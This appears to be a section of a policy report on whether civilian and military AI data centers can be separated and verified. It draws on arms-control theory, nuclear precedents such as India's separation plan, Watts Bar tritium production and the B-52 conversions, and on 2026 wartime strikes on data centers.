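Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* uses two properties to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much inspection a rival needs. Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy, and it determines how many other secrets an inspection might expose.

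| | Low integration | High integration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to distinguish | Few obstacles (long-range rockets after 1970) | Agreements with little or no inspection (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to distinguish | Agreements with intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) | The "dead zone", where agreements usually fail (cyber weapons, recent drones) |

A test of the theory on 24 weapons technologies covered 29 cases, because some of the technologies changed over time. It found strong support in 23 cases, moderate support in one, and neither support nor contradiction in five. The dead zone contained five cases, and only biotechnology had an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance.

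Space technology shows how a technology can enter the dead zone. In the 1960s, American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from weapons fairly easily. By the 1980s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Both armies and businesses relied on satellites by then. Three rounds of talks on banning antisatellite weapons failed. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might pose an unacceptable risk of disclosing information.

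Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone too, because military and civilian AI look alike from outside and AI will be used in so many systems that inspecting one could reveal the weaknesses of others. *Dual Use Deception* (2024), a summary of a talk they gave, published by Stanford's research center CISAC, applies the same label to AI foundation models. It suggests that states might do better to consider how AI changes existing weapons, which are easier to govern.

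The theory is useful, but it is weaker evidence about data centers than the number of cases suggests. Vaynman and Volpe scored the cases themselves, already knowing how the negotiations had ended. They also left out technologies that can be components of a weapon but not weapons themselves, such as microprocessors, so none of their cases resembles an agreement on AI chips, and their forecast for AI is an extrapolation.

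### Daley's mixed case

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that AI computing "sits uneasily between the cases" of missiles and biotechnology. Like a missile silo, a frontier cluster is a large installation that outsiders can find. But the same cluster may serve researchers, paying customers, spies and soldiers, just as a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector who checked the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing and which sites support its armed forces.

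Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, concludes that a verification system has to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, a property he calls "filterability". The inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, without trusting their promises. The hashes and short verdicts in Cankaya's design are an attempt at filterability. Daley says that whether such a system could work against a hostile state remains conjecture.

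He also warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. AI can find patterns in data that looks harmless today, such as by working out a laboratory's schedule of experiments from a series of compliance reports. A state that fears this will release less data. Its rival will then be less certain that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement will demand more access, which makes that fear worse.

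Technical evidence alone can't settle how much access is enough. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a calculation. The treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. The two sides of an AI agreement could argue in the same way over whether to require 1,000 random checks or 3,000.

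### Could separation take computing out of the dead zone?

Separation might change both of Vaynman and Volpe's properties, and rockets are an encouraging precedent. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States wanted inspections to tell missiles from space launchers, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos, while larger space rockets flew from well-known launch centers. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on missile limits.

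Space rockets and missiles became easier to tell apart partly because they went to different places, and separation could also put military and civilian computing in different places. But the rockets themselves also became different, whereas military and civilian AI chips may remain identical. Turning a space rocket program into a missile force takes time, while a company could give the ministry 25,000 chips in an afternoon by changing its software settings. Continuous monitoring might reveal the change, but an annual inspection probably wouldn't.

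Separation would do more to reduce integration at the campus. Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspections expose other secrets when other military systems are nearby or use similar technology. Moving the ministry's servers away would solve the first problem, but not the second if the ministry kept using an adapted copy of the company's model. An inspector who found a weakness in the civilian model might also have found one in the military's, so the sealed room would have to protect the weights even at a site with no military systems.

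The campus would then resemble the chemical industry, which has few links to military secrets but many to commercial ones. States accepted intrusive inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention after companies pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets. However, Vaynman and Volpe give modern biotechnology the same scores as chemical technology on both properties, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. Daley attributes that partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls.

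A frontier cluster is closer to the chemical case in one important way, because inspectors can count its chips and a large training run needs thousands of them. Military inference is closer to biotechnology, because it may need only a few servers, and their work can look just like civilian work. Separation could therefore make inspections of civilian training sites more acceptable, but it would do much less to open military computing to inspection.

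## How well civilian and military nuclear programs have been kept apart

Governments have tried to separate civilian from military nuclear work since the 1950s, and official records show how well some of those divisions held. India split its mixed civilian and military nuclear industry and opened part of it to inspectors. The United States made its civilian reactors available for inspection, then used one of them to supply its nuclear weapons. It also altered dozens of bombers so that Russia could distinguish them from nuclear bombers.

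### India's separation plan

India's weapons program grew out of its research on nuclear power, and for decades nobody drew a clear line between them. Canada supplied India's CIRUS reactor for peaceful purposes, but the reactor produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, according to Chari, an Indian security analyst. In July 2005 the United States promised to seek full civilian nuclear trade with India. In return, India would separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect the civilian side.

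India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006) sets out the division.

| Facilities | Treatment under the plan |
| --- | --- |
| 14 ordinary power reactors, 4 of them already inspected | Open to inspectors by 2014 |
| 8 other power reactors | Closed |
| 2 fast breeder reactors, a type that can make more plutonium than it uses | Closed |
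| A plant at Tarapur that extracts plutonium from used fuel | Inspected only during certain "campaigns" |
| 3 heavy-water plants | Called civilian, but not inspected |
| The CIRUS reactor | Shut down in 2010 |
| Future reactors | India decides |

The plan would raise the inspected share of India's ordinary nuclear power capacity from 19% to 65%. That figure excludes breeder reactors, which matter more for weapons than their size suggests. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that experts think a plan's credibility depends on the types of facilities it covers as well as the number.

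India chose which facilities to open to inspectors, a choice its plan calls "solely an Indian determination". The plan excludes any facility in a larger "hub of strategic significance", even one that normally does no military work. A reactor closed to inspectors could also go on supplying the public grid. A closed facility in India may therefore be a civilian power station that the government preferred not to have inspected.

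On the civilian side, inspectors rely heavily on bookkeeping. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors check the accounts with measurements, cameras and visits to confirm each building's layout. The basic sum is:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

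If a site starts the year with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 30, sends away 25 and can show inspectors only 103, 2 tonnes are missing (ignoring the small amount a reactor consumes). India's agreement with the IAEA applies these checks to named facilities, whereas most countries without nuclear weapons accept them on all their nuclear material. By October 2009, India had formally notified the IAEA of its plan and placed two reactors in Rajasthan under the agreement, according to Rediff.

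India's separation plan did not cleanly divide civilian facilities from military ones. Robertson and Carlson, in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, found in 2016 that the plan had created a third category of civilian facilities that nobody inspects. They also warned that some civilian sites could add to India's stock of uninspected, weapons-usable material without breaking the rules. The Tarapur plant can fall on both sides of the division, because inspectors apply safeguards only while it processes inspected fuel, and it can do other work between those campaigns. A data center that admitted inspectors only while it ran civilian jobs would have the same weakness.

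Critics of the deal also objected that imported fuel could free India's own uranium for weapons. India had little domestic uranium, and the United States promised to help it buy fuel abroad and build up a reserve. Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes a year, uses 350 in power reactors and has 50 left for weapons. If it imports 200 tonnes for the inspected reactors, it can divert 200 tonnes of its own to weapons, for a total of 250. The inspectors' accounts would still balance, because the diverted uranium never enters an inspected building. A government would also need enough reactors closed to inspectors to turn the extra uranium into plutonium. The argument describes what India could do and is not evidence that it did so.

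India had never offered to limit its weapons. The plan says the purpose was "not to constrain India's strategic programme", and Outlook India published the government's statement to parliament under the headline *No capping of our strategic programme*. The Congressional Research Service thought the Bush administration was asking Congress to accept less assurance than the usual standard provides, under which inspections cover all of a country's nuclear material. Inspections could give foreign suppliers good evidence that their fuel stayed in civilian reactors, but Pakistan and China could learn very little from them about how many weapons India could build.

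### America's voluntary inspections

The Department of Energy's *Interagency Review of the Nonproliferation Implications of Alternative Tritium Production Technologies* (1998) explains that the US policy of separating civilian and military nuclear industries developed gradually in the 1950s and 1960s. The policy helped power companies by freeing them from any direct connection with weapons, and it let the government show other countries that much of its nuclear work was peaceful.

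The separation between civilian and military programs always had exceptions. One reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for weapons while its steam generated electricity for sale. Weapons reactors in South Carolina also made plutonium for NASA's spacecraft. But from the mid-1960s until the 1998 review, no American commercial power reactor produced material for nuclear weapons.

As a recognized nuclear power, the United States did not have to accept IAEA inspections. In 1980 it volunteered to let the IAEA inspect any of its nuclear facilities not used for defense, partly to answer complaints that only countries without nuclear weapons had to be inspected. But in 1998 the IAEA was inspecting none of America's commercial nuclear power plants. The evidence that a given plant was civilian therefore came mainly from the government's own list of facilities open to inspection and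 from American regulators.

### Making tritium at Watts Bar

All American nuclear weapons need tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It decays by about 5.5% a year, so the government has to keep replacing it. The last reactor that made it for weapons closed in 1988, and for some years the United States relied on tritium from dismantled warheads.

In 1998 the Department of Energy was comparing several new sources of tritium for nuclear weapons. Using a commercial power reactor might cost as little as $613 million over seven years. A purpose-built particle accelerator would cost $3.4 billion to $4.4 billion, but it would keep the civilian industry out of weapons work. In December the department chose Watts Bar, a nuclear power plant in Tennessee. Nuclear Engineering International called the decision highly controversial because it seemed to bend a 53-year-old policy against mixing nuclear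 power with nuclear weapons.

Watts Bar belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government, and its reactor mainly produces electricity. Workers load the reactor with rods containing lithium in place of the boron rods most plants use. After about 18 months, they send the lithium rods to a defense site in South Carolina, which extracts the tritium.

None of this broke the law. A 1983 law forbids using plutonium or enriched uranium from commercial reactors in weapons, but it doesn't cover tritium. The IAEA doesn't track tritium either, and it told American diplomats that the Watts Bar reactor could stay on the list of sites eligible for inspection. An inspector could therefore have accounted for all the uranium at Watts Bar and reported nothing wrong, even though the plant was supplying tritium for the nuclear arsenal.

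The government preserved some separation. It kept tritium production in a government-owned plant and allowed only "unobligated" uranium in the reactor, meaning uranium that no foreign country had supplied, or helped to enrich, on condition of peaceful use. But GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014) shows that the department could meet the uranium restriction by changing records alone. If it had a ton of obligated uranium and needed a ton of unobligated uranium, it could exchange the labels with another owner without moving any uranium, a practice the industry calls flag swapping.

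URENCO, a European company that enriches uranium in New Mexico, thought even this restriction went too far. It argued that TVA could use its uranium at Watts Bar because the reactor mainly made electricity and tritium was a byproduct. The Department of Energy disagreed. Officials worried that other countries would cite the American example to justify using fuel bought for power stations in their own military programs. GAO found that only one of the three relevant agreements with foreign suppliers explicitly covered byproducts such as tritium.

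The exception grew in 2019, when regulators authorized Watts Bar's second reactor to make tritium, as the first had done since 2003. In April 2024 regulators allowed up to 2,496 rods in each reactor, according to the Tennessee Valley Authority's *Amended Record of Decision for the Production of Tritium* (2024). The agreement between the two agencies runs until November 2035.

Watts Bar shows that separations based on policy can be reversed. The 1983 ban still applies to the materials it names, but the government abandoned the wider practice of keeping power reactors out of weapons work when the alternative cost billions of dollars more. The House of Representatives had passed a ban on making tritium in commercial reactors, but it did not stop the project. However, the government reversed its policy in public. It reported to Congress, applied for license changes and published the number of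 rods, so a foreign government could follow the whole process without an inspector. A cloud company that gave its defense ministry more chips would not have to publish similar information.

The arrangement also resembles the one between the imagined campus and the ministry. A civilian reactor produces the fresh tritium that warheads need, and a separate defense site prepares it for use. The ministry likewise needs new versions of a model from a civilian cluster, and may fine-tune them at its own site. In both cases the military continues to depend on the civilian facility because tritium decays and models become outdated.

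### Bombers that Russia could recognize

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side's long-range nuclear weapons, including bombers. A bomber that could no longer carry nuclear weapons didn't count toward the limits, so each side had reason to convert some of its aircraft and to doubt the other's conversions.

The United States took the B-1 bomber out of its nuclear plans in 1994 and stopped spending money on its nuclear equipment, but the B-1 still counted as a nuclear bomber under arms control rules until 2007, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. The Air Force began physically converting the B-1s that year and finished in 2011.

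The Air Force then converted 41 of its B-52H bombers, starting in 2015. Thirty are in the active fleet, ten are in storage and one has since crashed, according to *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026). According to a Russian letter reported in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, technicians removed a connection box and the switch that enables the nuclear weapons, fitted a plate to prevent the switch from being reinstalled, took out cable connectors and capped the loose wires.

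The treaty allowed inspection of these changes. The converting side had to exhibit the first aircraft of each type and show how it differed from a nuclear one. After each conversion, it had to keep the bomber on the ground for 30 days so the other side could examine it.

The Air Force also made the converted aircraft recognizable from outside, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Select B-52s Enter Denuclearization*. A nuclear-capable B-52H has a prominent antenna on each side of its rear fuselage. Even people without inspection rights can use such differences. Scappatura and Tanter's *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers* (2024) is a visual guide for governments and citizens of countries that host the aircraft.

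However, the antenna is only a label, and a B-52H's ability to use nuclear weapons depends on the equipment inside. Russia was not satisfied with how the United States had disabled that equipment, and in February 2018 it complained that it could not confirm the 41 bombers, or 56 converted missile tubes on submarines, were unable to use nuclear weapons. The United States answered that the treaty did not require conversions to be permanent, and that Russia could keep inspecting to make sure nobody had reversed them.

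Podvig (2018), in *New START controversies*, thought Russia had a point about the missile tubes. He noted that the treaty required each side to let the other confirm a conversion but did not say the demonstration had to be convincing. The bombers worried him less, although he lacked details of the procedure. He argued that a bomber's conversion cannot be made irreversible, since it largely involves a socket that connects the weapon to the aircraft, and that both sides understood this risk.

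The American approach depended on continued inspections. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Congress had already authorized the Air Force to restore the converted bombers after the treaty expired, with a deadline of the end of 2029 if it chose to do so. The Air Force estimated the cost at $4.5 million, or $150,000 each for 30 bombers (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). Adam Smith, a senior Democratic congressman, expected it to cost far more. After the treaty expired, the Air Force said it could make the whole fleet nuclear-capable if the president ordered it.

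Reconversion would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52s from 46 to 76. Each can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the existing 46 could already carry 920, but Scappatura and Tanter cite an estimate that the United States has only about 500 for its B-52s. For now, the shortage of missiles limits the force more than the missing switches do. A rival deciding how much to worry about a reversible conversion should consider what else the other side would need to benefit from reversing it.

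### How computing differs

Baker's study of nuclear inspections notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Obtaining them in weapons-usable form is also the hardest step in building a bomb, so inspectors can focus on tracking the material. AI chips are also scarce and hard to make, but a military workload does not consume or change them, so tracking the chips alone would not show whether they had run one.

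| | Nuclear material | Converted bomber | AI chip | Model weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight and radiation | Yes | Yes, with access | No, because anyone holding the file can copy it |
| Does past military use leave a trace? | Often | Only if it required new equipment | No, unless someone recorded the job | Only if training changed the weights |
| What does a switch to military use require? | Often further processing at special plants | Refitting the nuclear equipment | Starting a different job | Copying a file |

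An inspector who arrives late at a nuclear plant can still learn a great deal. Wiping a surface with a cloth may pick up particles that reveal what the plant processed years earlier, and the accounts will still show a shortfall if uranium is missing. But after a chip finishes a job and clears its memory, nothing about it shows whether the customer was military or civilian. The hashes in Cankaya's design can replace this physical evidence, but only if someone records them while the job runs.

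The problem is worse with AI chips because they can change use quickly. Each batch of tritium at Watts Bar takes about 18 months, whereas chips could move to military work on Monday and back on Friday, between two inspections. Copying a model would be even harder to detect, because an inspector would find the civilian weights in place and unaltered even if the ministry had copied them the night before.

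### What an AI agreement could borrow

Inspecting only civilian sites and leaving military ones closed is the idea that carries over best to computing. India and the United States both kept their weapons sites closed to inspectors, which is probably why they agreed to inspections at all. Without a cap on computing at the closed sites, this approach would suit a chip supplier that wanted to know whether its products were being used for military work, but a rival would not learn from it how much military computing the inspected state had.

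The uranium objection applies to chips too. Suppose a state has a million chips and its army uses 200,000 of them. The state imports another 300,000 and promises to use them only in inspected civilian data centers. It could then move 300,000 of its original chips from civilian to military work, giving the army 500,000, and still pass every inspection. To prevent this, an agreement would have to count and cap the chips at the closed sites. India's plan included no such count or cap for uranium or weapons.

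The parties would also need to agree on the list of facilities and on what counts as military. India kept the right to classify future reactors as it liked, and a rival is unlikely to accept that. Watts Bar shows the danger of a narrow definition. If an agreement banned training on classified data at the campus but not making special versions of a commercial model for the ministry, the company could comply while doing much of the ministry's most important work.

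AI hardware could be given a physical difference like the one used for the B-52s. A military site meant only for inference could leave out the very fast links that join thousands of chips into a training cluster. Inspectors could check that the links were missing without reading any of the site's data, and installing them later would take time and might be visible. Inspections would have to continue because the change, like the one to the bombers, would be reversible. Leaving out the links would help a rival that feared secret training, but no similar measure is available to mark a translation job as civilian.

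Baker is fairly optimistic about applying nuclear methods to AI. He concludes that with enough preparation, including ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. But he was considering rules for large training runs, which apply regardless of the customer, so his conclusion applies more to monitoring frontier training than to proving that a shared cloud has no military users.

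He also recommends starting with an incomplete system that states can strengthen later, as they did with nuclear inspections. The early IAEA system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and governments tightened it after Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. But states may not take the later steps. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. A weak first agreement on computing could therefore stay weak for a long time.

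## How attackers have treated mixed and dedicated data centers

The nuclear examples come from peacetime, when a state that doubted another's separation could complain or ask for another inspection. In 2026, attackers in two wars struck data centers they had had no chance to inspect. Their choices are the best available evidence of whether separation would protect civilians, although the military uses of most of these sites remain uncertain.

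### The Gulf strikes

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 1, Iranian Shahed 136 attack drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, causing fires and power cuts. A strike also damaged an Amazon data center in Bahrain, apparently because a drone hit something nearby. Just Security could not establish whether Iran had been aiming at the data center.

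People in the region lost access to services such as banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The UAE sites were still not working normally on March 11.

Amazon groups its data centers into availability zones so that a fire or power cut in one shouldn't stop the others. Iran's attacks damaged several zones. On September 15, Amazon told customers that it could not recover anything they had stored only in one of its three Emirati zones (Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It said the same of anything stored only in Bahrain. Amazon said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Tangermann (2026), *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). Spreading data over several nearby sites protects against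 accidents, but an attacker can choose to hit all of them.

### Iran's reasons and target lists

Iranian state television said the March attacks were meant to identify what the sites did for enemy forces. Just Security objects that an attacker must establish this before striking, and that it is unclear how drones could have helped Iran find out.

On March 11, after a missile hit a bank building in Tehran, an Iranian military spokesman said the attack gave Iran a "free hand" against economic targets, according to IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026). Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets* reports that the Tasnim news agency published its list of American technology sites the same day and wrote of "infrastructure warfare". On March 31, state media threatened a dozen companies by name, including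 Microsoft and Google, but also Dell and HP, which are better known for making computers than for running clouds.

Iran attacked Bahrain again on April 1, but accounts differ on what it hit. NDTV's *Why Iran's drone strikes on data centres signal a new war frontier* cites a Financial Times report that a drone struck an Amazon data center. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026) describes missiles hitting the headquarters of Batelco, a telecommunications company that hosts Amazon equipment. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's center to avenge "assassinations" and called the American companies "espionage" firms, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). They also claimed to have attacked Oracle's data center in Dubai.

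Days later, Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and others. It would be the same size as the imagined campus.

On July 21, after the fighting resumed, the Guards said they had fired cruise missiles at Amazon's main site in Bahrain in retaliation for a US strike on an unfinished Iranian nuclear power plant. The next day, TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation. By July 30, The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026) had reported that satellite images supported the claim. It also reported that Iran gave a military reason for the attack, saying the US military used AI on Amazon's platform.

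Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so the July attack can't have stopped many workloads there, military or civilian. The attack looks more like punishment, or an attempt to discourage rebuilding. On November 30, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, gave an openly economic reason for future attacks. He threatened the "greatest economic crisis of the century" if the United States struck again, according to *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026).

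The most important unknown is whether any of the Amazon sites did military work. Published accounts disagree. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud but has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. Even Amazon might not know everything its customers were doing. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque "even to providers themselves".

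### Strikes in Iran

On March 11, a missile destroyed a building in Tehran belonging to the state-owned Bank Sepah. NDTV says US or Israeli forces apparently fired it. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) calls the building the bank's digital security center, whereas Iran's foreign minister described it as a bank branch full of employees.

The bank's uses are clearer than those of Amazon's sites. The Jerusalem Post reports that Sepah is largely responsible for paying Iran's armed forces, including the Revolutionary Guards, and that it was processing their salaries when the missile hit. The United States had sanctioned the bank for helping finance Iran's defense ministry, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). Ordinary customers couldn't use online banking after the strike, but an apparent cyberattack had disrupted the service the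 day before.

The United States and Israel also struck a data center at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran that supports Iran's AI work, according to Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Strikes*. The university's president called it a scientific institution dedicated to spreading knowledge. The attackers may have wanted to set back Iranian AI, or they may have suspected the center of working for the armed forces.

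### Strikes in Ukraine and Russia

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centers in mid-September. Its Defense Ministry said the centers handled intelligence data for Ukraine's armed forces, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026) reports that on October 6 the ministry named four more centers that Russia had struck to disrupt military logistics and the control of troops.

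Oleksandr Fedienko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, said the authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications, though he would have reason to say so even if they had. The harm to civilians is well documented. About 100,000 households in Kyiv had internet disruptions after a strike on September 23, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). A later strike interrupted several television channels. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks Russia is trying to damage Ukraine's economy.

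Russia damaged a data center belonging to the telecommunications company Datagroup on September 25, but the company limited its losses by keeping its services running from other sites. On October 19, a ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup data center, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

On October 8, Ukrainian drones started a fire at a data center in Sasovo owned by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. The site occupies part of a machine-tool factory and houses two of the three supercomputers that Yandex built to train its language models. Yandex would not say whether the attack had damaged them, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* (2026) reports that the attack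 disrupted email, a bank and Russian Railways.

By October 11, drones had hit Yandex data centers in the Kaluga and Vladimir regions as well as the one in Sasovo. This suggests that the target was the company's whole network, although the Sasovo strike alone could look like an attempt to stop AI training, or even an attack on the factory. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, reports that Kyiv called the attacks retaliation for Russia's strikes on similar targets, and places them within a wider campaign against infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses need.

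### Would separation have mattered?

Civilian use did not deter any of these attacks. Whether separation would have prevented them depends on what the attackers wanted and what they would have believed.

| Attack | Did suspected military use draw it? | Would separation have been visible and believed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon in the Gulf, March | Iran said so | Probably not without inspections |
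| Amazon in Bahrain, July | Partly, by Iran's account, but it also cited retaliation | Probably not, and it wouldn't have removed the wish to retaliate |
| Bank Sepah | Plausibly, because of military pay | Perhaps, if the bank had openly moved military pay elsewhere |
| Sharif University | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ukrainian data centers | Russia said so, but analysts see an economic aim | Doubtful, since several were in ordinary office buildings |
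| Yandex in Russia | Ukraine's public explanation was retaliation | Probably irrelevant |

The March attacks partly tested separation without verification. The public US rule against storing military data at commercial sites abroad without special permission did not stop Iran from attacking. But the rule did not cover other countries' armed forces, and Iran could not check whether the United States was following it. Iran might have found the separation more convincing if it could have inspected it.

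Even if Iran had believed that a data center had no military customers, that would not have protected it if Iran mainly wanted to cause economic harm. Iran was also attacking its neighbors' refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), and none of these needed a military customer to become a target.

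### Sites that nobody attacked

These cases can't show how often civilian use deters attacks, because when deterrence works there is no strike to report. Iran's list named around 30 sites, but Iran is known to have hit only a few of them. It may have spared the others because civilians depended on them, but air defenses, a shortage of missiles or a wish to keep targets in reserve could also explain it.

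The cases also can't show whether mixed sites are safer than dedicated ones. Suppose attackers struck 6 of 60 mixed data centers and 2 of 4 dedicated military ones. News reports would describe three times as many attacks on mixed sites as on dedicated ones, even though each dedicated site was five times as likely to be attacked.

Attacks on dedicated sites may also be harder to notice. Iran struck American military facilities in the Gulf, and if one of them contained a server room, the news probably reported only an attack on a base. Some dedicated sites were out of Iran's reach, such as the data centers in Iowa and Virginia that, according to The Intercept, serve Microsoft's cloud regions for the Defense Department. Iran's failure to hit them is therefore not evidence of restraint.

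### Two aims and two arrangements

On the imagined campus, the ministry's 50 megawatts can either stay or move to a separate, declared site. One attacker wants to weaken the country's war effort, and another wants to stop its AI program.

| Attacker's aim | If the ministry stays on the campus | If the ministry has its own site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaken the war effort | Strikes the campus, and civilians lose its services | Strikes the ministry's site and can spare the campus |
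| Stop the AI program | Strikes the campus, perhaps destroying the ministry's servers too | Strikes the campus, while the ministry's site survives |

Separation can protect civilians from an attacker who wants to weaken the war effort, provided the attacker believes the ministry has left. It does little against an attacker who wants to stop the AI program, because the training cluster, which a rival would threaten under MAIM, is still on the campus. If the cluster were attacked, the hospitals and banks that share the campus would lose their services whether or not the ministry had moved.

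An attacker who wants to damage the economy, as Rezaei threatened to do, would also still strike the campus. The benefit of separation therefore depends on how likely each kind of attacker is. If an attack happens, a rough estimate of the chance that it hits the separated campus is:

1 − q × b

Here q is the chance that the attacker mainly wants to weaken the armed forces, and b is the chance that such an attacker believes the separation is real and spares the campus. If q is 80% and b is 50%, the campus has a 60% chance of being hit. If q is 30%, the chance rises to 85%. The formula assumes that separation doesn't change how likely an attack is.

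For the ministry, the main disadvantage of separation is that it shows an enemy which site is military. Suppose the campus has 20 equal buildings, the ministry's jobs are spread across all of them, and each building takes two missiles to destroy. An enemy would need 40 missiles to destroy all the ministry's computing on the campus, but perhaps only two if that computing moved to a new site with one building.

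An attack on the new site would also be easier to justify. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a scholar of international law, told The Intercept that a data center "used solely or primarily for military applications is targetable". Air defenses, underground halls or copies at other military sites could reduce the danger.

### Moving work back in a crisis

A state that had honestly separated its computing might undo this when a war began. It could need more chips than it had bought, as the Israeli army did in 2023, or an enemy could destroy its military site. The campus would still have hundreds of thousands of chips, and probably a version of the model that the ministry used. The ministry would only have to send its data and load any special version of the model.

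A rival could foresee this and decide not to spare the campus. In the earlier strike model, destroying a purely civilian site brought a gain of 2 and caused a harm of 4, and stopping the military jobs was worth 6. If there is a probability r that the military jobs have moved to the civilian site, the expected gain from striking it is:

2 + 6 × r

An attacker who weighs gain and harm equally will strike once r exceeds one-third. So separation could fail to protect the campus even if the attacker thought the military jobs were probably still elsewhere.

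The rival might also have a reason to strike early. If it expected the ministry to move its jobs to the campus after losing its own site, it might attack both sites at once. The government, expecting this, might move the jobs before the first strike. This resembles Acton's crisis instability, with computers as the forces each side fears losing.

Spare chips at military sites would reduce the temptation to move military work back to the campus, although a reserve big enough for a war could cost billions of dollars. The state could also slow a return by keeping the campus off military networks and not giving it the secure rooms and cleared staff that classified work requires. Carroll's plan for borrowing commercial chips in an emergency would make a return easier and a promise to keep military work away less believable.

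Inspections would help less in a war than in peacetime. The inspectors would probably leave when the fighting began, and the defense ministry could move its workloads back into the data center the same day. Remote monitoring might keep working for longer, but if the data stopped arriving, a rival would have to decide whether the cause was cheating or a damaged cable. Physical obstacles to moving military workloads back would therefore be more useful than a recent clean inspection.

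### What would settle the question

A good study would cover every data center that an attacker could reach, including those the attacker left alone. It would record what each one was used for, what the attacker believed it was used for, how well defended it was and who owned it. Ownership matters because Iran might attack an American company's civilian site while sparing a local company's, which could make separation look less effective than it was.

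Even then, counting attacks would take a long time to show whether separation protects civilian sites. Suppose mixed sites have a 10% chance of being attacked during a war, and separation cuts this to 5% for civilian sites. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 430 sites of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, because one order can lead to attacks on several sites, as may have happened with Yandex.

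Researchers could learn more from a before-and-after comparison. If a state under attack moved its military computing to declared sites and let a neutral body confirm the move, researchers could see whether the enemy changed its targets. A fall in attacks on civilian sites would be encouraging, especially if attacks on other economic targets continued at the same rate. If attacks on the declared military sites also rose, separation would have moved the danger to those sites instead of reducing it.

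Attackers' targeting files or interviews with their planners would be better evidence still, because they could show whether an attacker knew that a site was civilian and whether it spared the site for that reason. Governments rarely release such records soon after a war. But Amazon and the governments that use its cloud could already say whether any military jobs ran at the Gulf sites. If none did, actual military use can't have been the reason for the attacks, though a mistaken belief in it still could have been.
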